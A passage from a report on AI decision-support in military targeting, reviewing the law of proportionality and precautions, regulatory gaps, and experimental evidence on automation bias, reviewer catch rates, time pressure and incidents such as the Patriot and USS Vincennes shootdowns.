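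Dorsey mainly objects that the rule requires comparing two things with no common unit. Nobody can say how many lives an ammunition store is worth without knowing what the ammunition is for, how soon the enemy will need it and whether there is another way to stop it. Estimates also tend to omit harm that is hard to count, such as secondary explosions, displacement and mental injury. The legal test is instead what a reasonable commander would have concluded in good faith from the information available.

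The estimates can still be useful. The ICRC accepts computerised casualty estimates as one source among several, and Dorsey wants armed forces to compare the harm they expected with the harm that occurred. A force cannot discover that its estimates are always too low unless it records them.

A misread context can distort both the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage in a proportionality calculation. Suppose the staff expect two deaths in the house opposite the warehouse and consider this acceptable for destroying an ammunition store. Their estimate leaves out the twelve men unloading flour because the target folder counts them as enemy personnel. The strike would kill 14 civilians, destroy the town's food and bring no military advantage. A more precise blast model would not reveal these errors. Dorsey therefore treats proportionality as a final safeguard, for use after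 the attacker has taken all feasible precautions and some civilian harm still seems unavoidable.

### If the approver trusted the machine in good faith

Responsibility cannot pass to the software, and Blanchard and Bruun note that states agree on this for both autonomous weapons and decision support. But a wrong strike does not automatically make the approver guilty, because the law judges a decision by the information reasonably available when it was made.

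If the commander had staff check the no-strike list, ask the humanitarian liaison office and look for a tenant, and they found no sign of an aid agency, the strike would be a terrible mistake but probably lawful. If the commander knew that the system often confused relief convoys with ammunition deliveries and still approved the nomination without checking it, sincere belief in the output would be a poor defence. Woodcock and Dorsey stress that the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the commander knew *or should have known* about the risk.

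Responsibility is harder to assign when the warning existed but never reached the commander. A former US intelligence analyst alleged that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, and that leaders knowingly tolerated much longer gaps. Writing about Minab, Woodcock and Dorsey argue that this allegation, if true, bears on whether the military authorities should have foreseen attacks on civilian sites. Their argument about the institution is strong, but it proves less about an individual who approved one entry on a list and had no access to the analysts' complaints.

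Criminal guilt usually requires more than carelessness. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to direct an attack *intentionally* against civilians or civilian objects. A mistake of fact excludes guilt if it removes that intent, as it normally would for a commander who honestly believed that the warehouse held ammunition. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could also suffice, but negligence could not. A reviewer who knows that many nominations are wrong and approves them without looking could come close to recklessness, though one who has been told that the system is reliable probably would not.

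The state remains responsible for violations by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty of a crime. But a violation can be difficult to prove, according to Blanchard and Bruun, because people may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its output and because many people may have contributed to the result. In the warehouse case, the contributors would include the developers, the officer who set the threshold, the analyst who accepted the nomination and the commander. Each may have relied in good faith on somebody else's work. This can happen in any large staff, but the software adds contributors and makes their influence harder to trace.

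### Rules for weapons and a gap for advice

These general duties apply to decision support, but the more detailed rules on military autonomy mostly concern weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", governs the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. A system that only recommends a target, such as a warehouse, may fall outside these rules, and the directive does not specify what evidence a reviewer needs before accepting a recommendation.

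Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be lawful to use. Blanchard and Bruun consider it unclear how far this requirement covers decision support. The ICRC argues that it applies whenever a system forms part of a weapon or influences how forces use one, and that the review should also consider automation bias.

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, in a group of government experts set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's mandate does not cover decision support, which has had no comparable forum. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for policymakers.

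| Option | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons | Draws on a decade of work on human control | Covers only a few systems, or spreads the talks too thinly |
| Create a separate process | Leaves room for issues such as data collection and human rights | Takes time and money, and could produce conflicting rules |
| Take no specific approach | Keeps discussion of military AI flexible | Likely to yield only general principles |

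They consider all three defensible and recommend that states examine whether a dedicated process is needed. The rules could conflict, because software that sends a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer could count as advice under one set and as part of a weapon under another.

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch both want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but they differ on decision-support systems. The ICRC would allow them under conditions such as realistic testing, user training and reviews after use, but would exclude them from nuclear command and control. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until states can ensure reliable data, systems that users can understand and a pace that people can manage. The moratorium would prevent harm from systems that nobody has properly tested, but it would also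 halt any that misread fewer targets than human analysts do. States have published too little about their systems' errors for outsiders to tell how common either kind of system is.

UN discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons is still at an early stage. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on it, and a year later it adopted Resolution 80/58, which led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch urged states to use the exchanges to discuss red lines and how the duty to take precautions applies to AI. Such exchanges can set an agenda, but binding rules on decision support would require separate negotiations.

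## Whether people catch wrong advice from a machine

A duty to verify nominations protects nobody if the reviewer sees no reason to doubt them. Since the 1990s, psychologists and engineers have run experiments in which a computer gives people advice, some of it wrong, and have counted how often people notice. Most participants were students or members of the public, and few of the tasks closely resembled targeting. But armed forces have published little about how many wrong nominations their reviewers stop, so these experiments are the main public evidence.

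### Following wrong advice and missing what is not flagged

Automation bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a reviewer approves the warehouse as an ammunition store although a photograph in the folder shows men carrying sacks of flour. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a charity has turned a house near the warehouse into a clinic, but the map does not outline it in blue. A reviewer who relies on the outlines may never look closely enough to notice the ambulances outside.

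Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid in a simulated flight with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They tracked a moving circle with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error by glancing across the screen.

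Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none.

The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. That gain could justify using the aid in a cockpit if the extra errors are minor. Targeting is harder to judge, because finding five more real ammunition stores does not make up for bombing the town's flour.

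### Why people stop checking

Checking a machine's advice takes effort, which people can avoid by simply accepting it. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, links complacency to having other tasks that compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

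People who follow wrong advice may have overlooked the contrary evidence, or they may have seen it and trusted the machine more. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine that they were flying an aircraft with one failing engine. The computer indicated engine 1 and the gauges indicated engine 2. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average they favoured neither source, and mostly went with whichever was more reliable. People can weigh a machine's advice sensibly when the contrary evidence is next to it and equally prominent, which suggests that many errors of commission happen because people don't look at that evidence. However, these students had nothing else to do and did not have to search for the evidence, whereas the evidence about the warehouse is in a lease that does not appear on the reviewer's screen.

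Misplaced trust is a second explanation. In the flight simulation, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds. But the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when 94 percent were. Someone can believe that a machine is wrong almost one time in five and still follow it every time, because on each occasion it is probably right. Students who thought that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, although they may have thought so because they checked the gauges and discovered more of its faults.

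People can also feel that the machine takes over part of their responsibility. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make some airline pilots feel more accountable during simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. A rule that a named officer must sign each nomination may therefore change little if the officer sees the signature as a formality.

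The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely tells investigators after a strike that they saw confirmation of the target could therefore be mistaken.

### Missiles, aircraft and simulated drone strikes

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to divert to a new target. Sixty-four engineering students made the choice from a printed table, once with the computer's ranking of three candidate missiles and once without. For half of the students, the scenario included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

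The ranking made the students faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Those with a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those with a correct one. This is unusually close to a context misreading, because the algorithm had processed its data properly but lacked a fact available to the human. Some students had access to that fact and still chose the wrong missile. The test was small, with only one decision per student in each condition, but it led Cummings and Guerlain to leave recommendations out of the next prototype, which listed the missiles that could reach the target and let the operator choose.

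Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. About half the advice was wrong.

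Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 percent with more of both, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to rely on AI but too little to recognise its limits.

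A change of answer can be an improvement, so these percentages do not measure automation bias directly. The share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rather than creating one is more informative. Among people who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their knowledge of AI increased.

Participants deferred much more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024). In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could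 mean the deaths of children, and the robot had said that it could be wrong.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference in the laboratory. Participants who were less sure of their first answer deferred to the robot more often. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

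These results do not show that two-thirds of military reviewers would abandon a correct judgement. The participants had nothing to check because the symbol had disappeared, and nobody told them how often the robot was right. In the online experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and deferring to it was reasonable if they believed that. A reviewer with only a vague impression of a site and no independent evidence is in a similar position.

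### Whether training helps

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check every answer against a guide, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the public.

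The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still undergoing tests, whereas the comparison group changed theirs about equally often for both. Trusting a well-tested adviser more would normally be sensible, but in the experiment about half of the advice was wrong under either description. Military reviewers could face the same problem if a model is officially accredited but they haven't been told its error rate in the field.

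Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar, and they were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The gap remained after adjusting statistically for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex, but the study cannot show whether it came from what West Point taught the cadets or from the kind of person it admits.

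*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. Cadets also have not yet spent months approving nominations that are nearly always correct. That routine could make them better at spotting the exceptions, or it could lead them to think that checking is a waste of time.

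### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct machine advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion, which can be just as deadly as accepting wrong advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. A reviewer who overrules a machine can therefore make a strike on civilians more likely.

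*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, reports that trust in a machine drops quickly after failures and recovers slowly. A targeting staff that has just seen its software mistake a bus for a missile launcher may then ignore a correct warning from it about a school.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, found that many participants questioned whether a robot adviser could understand morality. None reported following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. This shows that people do not automatically accept a machine's authority on moral questions. But the participants' written explanations do not show how much the advice influenced them, since people who follow a recommendation can usually find a reason for it afterwards. A targeting recommendation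 may also look like a technical finding about a building rather than moral advice, even though lives depend on it.

It is hard to say how common aversion is. Kahn and colleagues classified about 45 percent of the rounds as rejections of correct AI advice, among both the cadets and the public. Only about half of the advice was correct, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes many rounds in which they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have kept an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

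A high catch rate can reflect aversion as well as good review. A reviewer who rejected every nomination would have a catch rate of 100 percent but would be useless to the commander. Overall, the cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of rounds, compared with 23 percent for the public. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may come from a general reluctance to change their minds, and some from having already been right.

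### When people and machines do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many fields, and the AI systems in them are now old. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in military decision support.

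On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. When people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their results by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54.

One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns with an AI of the same accuracy.

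| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. People who could barely detect fake reviews had no sound basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

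In targeting, an officer who knows how relief convoys work and can find out who rents the warehouse is likely to judge its purpose better than the software, so review should help. An officer who has only the same satellite image as the software may judge worse than it does and could make its results less accurate. The average gain over people working alone also measures only the quality of individual decisions, not the effect of making ten times as many.

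Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments underestimate what people can do. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. A typical participant completed 30 tasks in a single session without practice, which left little chance to find out when the AI was unreliable.

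When participants received such feedback, the combination tended to do slightly better than the stronger of the two alone, and without feedback it tended to do slightly worse. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output. In those cases, the combination was about 0.30 standard deviations better than the stronger of the two with feedback, and 0.31 worse without it. The estimates with feedback are uncertain. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

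If Berger and colleagues are right, the quality of review will depend partly on the feedback reviewers get after a strike. People learn from feedback when it is accurate and prompt, but reviewers often can't expect it to be either. If the assessment of the warehouse strike records only a destroyed ammunition store and dead enemy personnel, the reviewer will conclude that the nomination was correct and trust the next one more.

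### Second reviewers and real stakes

A military nomination usually passes through several people, but most experiments tested individuals. In another of her NASA experiments, Skitka compared 48 students who flew the simulator alone with 48 pairs. The pairs did no better, even though both members were responsible for monitoring the display; the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. Across all the crews, students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Training that explained automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

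If the two members of a pair had checked independently, and either could have stopped an error, the pairs would have followed fewer than two of the six wrong instructions. In practice, the second person added little or nothing. Skitka points to research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. In one such experiment, people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

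A targeting staff differs from these crews in ways that could make it better or worse at catching errors. Its lawyers, intelligence analysts and planners have different expertise and may use different sources, while the two students looked at the same screen. But the staff work in sequence, so each person knows that someone has already approved the nomination and that someone else will review it later. The analyst and the commander may each rely on the other to catch mistakes.

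Higher stakes do not reliably prevent automation bias, though they could make people more careful. In the 2003 Iraq war, for example, Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, including errors in the automated identification of aircraft and an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In such an organisation, an operator who accepts the machine's classification may simply be following procedure. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that an army that tells staff in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can get bad results even if no individual is biased.

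### What the results imply for the catch rate

Some of these experiments allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. In the flight simulations, it is the share of wrong instructions that students did not follow. In the aircraft test, people who were already wrong before the AI agreed with them also count as missing the error. If cadets' first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as their practice answers, 77 percent were right. Wrong advice then led them to abandon a right answer in about 8 percent of cases, which leaves a catch rate of about 69 percent. The same calculation for the public gives 34 percent.

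| Experiment | Participants | Approximate catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight simulation | Students with an aid | 35% |
| Skitka, crew experiment | Students alone or in pairs | 46% |
| Kahn and colleagues, aircraft test | Young members of the public | 34% |
| Kahn and colleagues, aircraft test | West Point cadets | 69% |

All four figures are below the 80 percent assumed in the invented opening comparison, where reviewers missed ten of 50 wrong nominations. At the rates in this table, they would miss between about 16 and 33. Human approval would still stop between a third and two-thirds of the errors, which is better than letting the software strike alone. But that is far below the 96 percent needed to match the staff without AI, who made two wrong strikes.

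The catch rate may also fall as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a better model cuts the share of wrong nominations from 5 to 2.5 percent, but reviewers relax and their catch rate drops from 80 to 60 percent. Ten wrong strikes per 1,000 nominations would go ahead, the same number as before, while a force that measured only its software's accuracy would expect the number to fall to five.

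These percentages do not transfer directly to a targeting staff. Professional reviewers may have hours instead of seconds, and they can ask colleagues for help. But the students in the simulator had a correct gauge to check, and participants in the easier rounds of the aircraft test could compare the wings and tail with a guide. When software misreads context, there may be nothing on the screen that contradicts it. If reviewers see only the data that the software misread, they could miss the warehouse error almost every time, however attentive they are.

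None of these experiments measured how often reviewers look for independent evidence, for example by calling an aid agency, or whether they find it. They also didn't test whether a junior analyst who discovers the lease can persuade a commander to take the warehouse off the list.

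## How time and the number of targets limit human review

Finding the lease on the warehouse takes time, and the more nominations a staff receives, the less time it has for each. The opening comparison of forces with and without AI used this formula:

wrong strikes = nominations × share wrong × (1 − catch rate)

It held the catch rate at 80 percent, but the rate will probably fall if reviewers are rushed. Suppose a staff handles 50 nominations a day, 10 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the wrong ones. The force then buys software that produces ten times as many nominations and halves the share that are wrong, but the rushed reviewers catch only 30 percent of the wrong ones. These figures are invented and assume that reviewers approve every correct nomination.

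| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations a day | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong nominations | 5 | 25 |
| Wrong nominations caught | 3 | 7.5 |
| Wrong strikes | 2 | 17.5 |
| Wrong strikes as a share of approved strikes | 4.3% | 3.6% |

The force could truthfully report that its strikes had become more accurate, even though the number of wrong strikes had risen almost ninefold. To get back to two wrong strikes a day, reviewers would have to catch 92 percent of the wrong nominations.

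Catch rates measured in other professions are well below that. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors (29 percent of the smallest and 55 percent of the largest) and disputed 10 percent of the correct ratings.

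At the *EduPanel* rates, a targeting staff reviewing the 500 nominations would stop 11 of the 25 wrong ones but also object to about 47 of the 475 correct ones. More than four in five of the staff's objections would be mistaken, which would give a commander a reason to press them to object less.

### How many minutes each nomination gets

Reviewing 500 nominations for 20 minutes each takes 167 hours, which is a full eight-hour shift for 21 people. One person could review all 500 in 2.8 hours at 20 seconds each, the time that reviewers in Gaza reportedly spent on some targets.

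*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a simple way to estimate the effect of lost review minutes by modeling checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find an error. Each additional minute adds less to this chance than the one before.

If the original staff in the invented example spent 20 minutes on each nomination, their catch rate of 60 percent implies a κ of about 22 minutes. With the same κ, reviewers would catch 30 percent of the errors in eight minutes, 9 percent in two minutes and 1.5 percent in 20 seconds. To keep wrong strikes at two a day, they would have to catch 92 percent, which would take 55 minutes per nomination, or about 459 hours a day for all 500. That is more than 27 times the 17 hours a day the original staff needed, for ten times as many nominations,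 even though the new software is wrong half as often.

Real errors do not follow such a neat curve. Reviewers can catch some within seconds by checking the no-strike list, while others take a day of phone calls to find.

Reviewers also decide how long to look. In Lijo's model, people who underestimate the error rate finish sooner and let more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate a tenth of the real one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs instead of none. People may respond less sharply, but a targeting staff that hears its software is highly reliable has the same reason to cut its checks short.

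A force can justify brief checks only if it has evidence that errors are rare. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, staff would have to check about 300 nominations thoroughly and find no errors before they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are wrong. They would have to repeat this check in a new war or region.

### Errors that more time does not reveal

Lijo's formula assumes that the reviewer is checking information that could reveal the error. That is often untrue when the reviewer and the software rely on the same data.

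Suppose 80 percent of the errors come from a target database that reviewers also consult, and that reviewers catch 5 percent of those errors and 80 percent of the rest. They then catch 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 20 percent of all errors. Of the 25 wrong nominations a day, 20 come from the database, and reviewers catch one of them. They catch four of the other five, so 20 wrong strikes go ahead.

Reviewers gain little by studying the same material more carefully. If they caught every error that did not come from the database, the overall share of errors caught would rise only to 24 percent. If a second source instead let them catch half of the database errors, that share would rise to 56 percent. An hour spent trying to reach the aid agency is therefore likely to be more useful than another hour with the target folder.

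A reviewer who uses separate sources may still make the same mistake as the AI, because some cases are hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example from breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI. Similarly, a relief convoy that travels at night with armed guards could mislead both an experienced officer and the software.

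### Deciding against the clock

In experiments on time pressure, a deadline usually makes decisions worse, but it does not always make people rely more on the machine.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission by accepting or rejecting a computer's advice. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Making the aid more transparent improved their decisions overall but did not remove the effect of the shorter deadline. A targeting platform that explains its nominations could have the same problem if nobody has time to read the explanations.

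The order in which people see the advice may also matter. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. The shorter time reduced performance both for people without an aid and for those who saw the computer's advice before inspecting the image, but not for those who saw it afterwards. People and the computer together still mostly did worse than the computer alone.

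Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds per image. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for a certain genetic test.

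The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. But in 7 percent of the assisted estimates, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer, and this share was the same with and without the deadline. The deadline made these mistakes larger, raising the average error from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points, though each average rests on only 19 cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that the more experienced participants relied less on the AI.

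In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice, and then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. Ratings averaged 75 without AI advice and 69 with it, and were about two points lower under the 4-second deadline than the 15-second one. Salatino and colleagues report no corresponding change in how often participants attacked, so it is unclear whether feeling less responsible changed any decisions.

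However, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestions when they had longer to make the final decision. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, a study with logic puzzles, reports that the effect of a deadline depends on the type of AI assistance and on the person.

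All of these deadlines are artificial. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally have a pile of specimens to get through, with no time limit for each one. Similarly, a targeting staff with 500 nominations can spend an hour on one doubtful site only by spending less time on the others.

### Looking for errors that are rare

Reviewers may also miss errors because they seldom see one. Psychologists have studied this problem with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in X-ray images of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of the objects they were looking for when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence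 effect with probe trials*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The average shift may be overstated because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can mean that weaker results went unpublished.

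Reviewers looking for wrong nominations, like baggage screeners looking for knives, are searching for something rare, although recognising a knife in a suitcase differs from working out who rents a warehouse. If reviewers are also more likely to miss an error when errors are rarer, more accurate software would lower the share of wrong nominations they catch, even if their workload did not increase.

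Extra time may not solve this problem. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between searches with and without time limits. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together, but neither helped. Of the methods they tried, only short bursts of images with many targets, combined with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, but this method also produced more false alarms.

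Feedback can worsen review when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. This complicates Berger and colleagues' argument for giving people feedback, because even accurate feedback could lead reviewers to expect no errors.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

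US air-defence crews faced a similar imbalance during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Army's Patriot system engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriots also shot down two friendly jets, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that these shootdowns made up 18 percent of all Patriot engagements.

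In the first case, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew trusted the classification, as the Army had trained it to do. The Defense Science Board explained that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. According to an Army briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the officers' skill at tracking everything else in the air.

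The crews also had little independent evidence. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and links to other radars were so weak that a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers back to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18. Nobody had approved a recommendation, so this case is weaker evidence about human review than the Tornado, but it illustrates that a pause for a second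 look is useless if the person in charge does not know which action will end it.

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre later asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode.

In 1988, crew members on the USS Vincennes made a different mistake, reporting that an Iranian airliner was descending towards them when their ship's Aegis system showed it climbing. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it shot the airliner down only about seven minutes after takeoff. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their displays.

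Because more trust in the machine's data might have saved the airliner and less trust might have saved the Tornado, general advice to trust software either more or less would not have prevented both losses. The crews needed to know whether the machine was right in the case before them, and they had very little time to find out.

### Does faster software leave more time to check?

A strike on a warehouse rarely has to happen within minutes, so faster software could in principle give reviewers more time. The best-known measure of the time saved comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and observed one exercise. The study is the source of the comparison between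 targeting cells of about 20 people and those of more than 2,000.

The comparison does not cover error rates, and the exercises end with live fire at practice targets, so they don't test whether staff would overlook a lease showing that a building has tenants. Still, Probasco describes benefits beyond speed. Without Maven, staff do many steps by hand, which creates opportunities for mistakes. Soldiers who noticed that a model performed worse as the weather changed could get the developers to improve it quickly.

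Army leaders hope to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all had to look at every target, the same 20 people would have an average of 24 seconds for each look.

Those who expect AI to free time for checking can point to Drew Cukor's estimate that analysts once had only 3 percent of their time left for analysis. Even a modest saving on other tasks could greatly increase that share. In *Algorithms of war* (2023), Stewart and Hinds, two advisers at the ICRC, reply that this argument oversimplifies targeting. They accept that AI could help collect information that protects civilians, but argue that people need time throughout the process, not only before the final decision.

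To test the first argument, suppose the invented staff originally spent three hours finding each of their 50 targets and 20 minutes checking it, a total of 167 hours a day. The new software cuts the search to three minutes per target and the share of wrong nominations to 5 percent. The staff still have 167 hours a day, and they find errors at the same speed as before.

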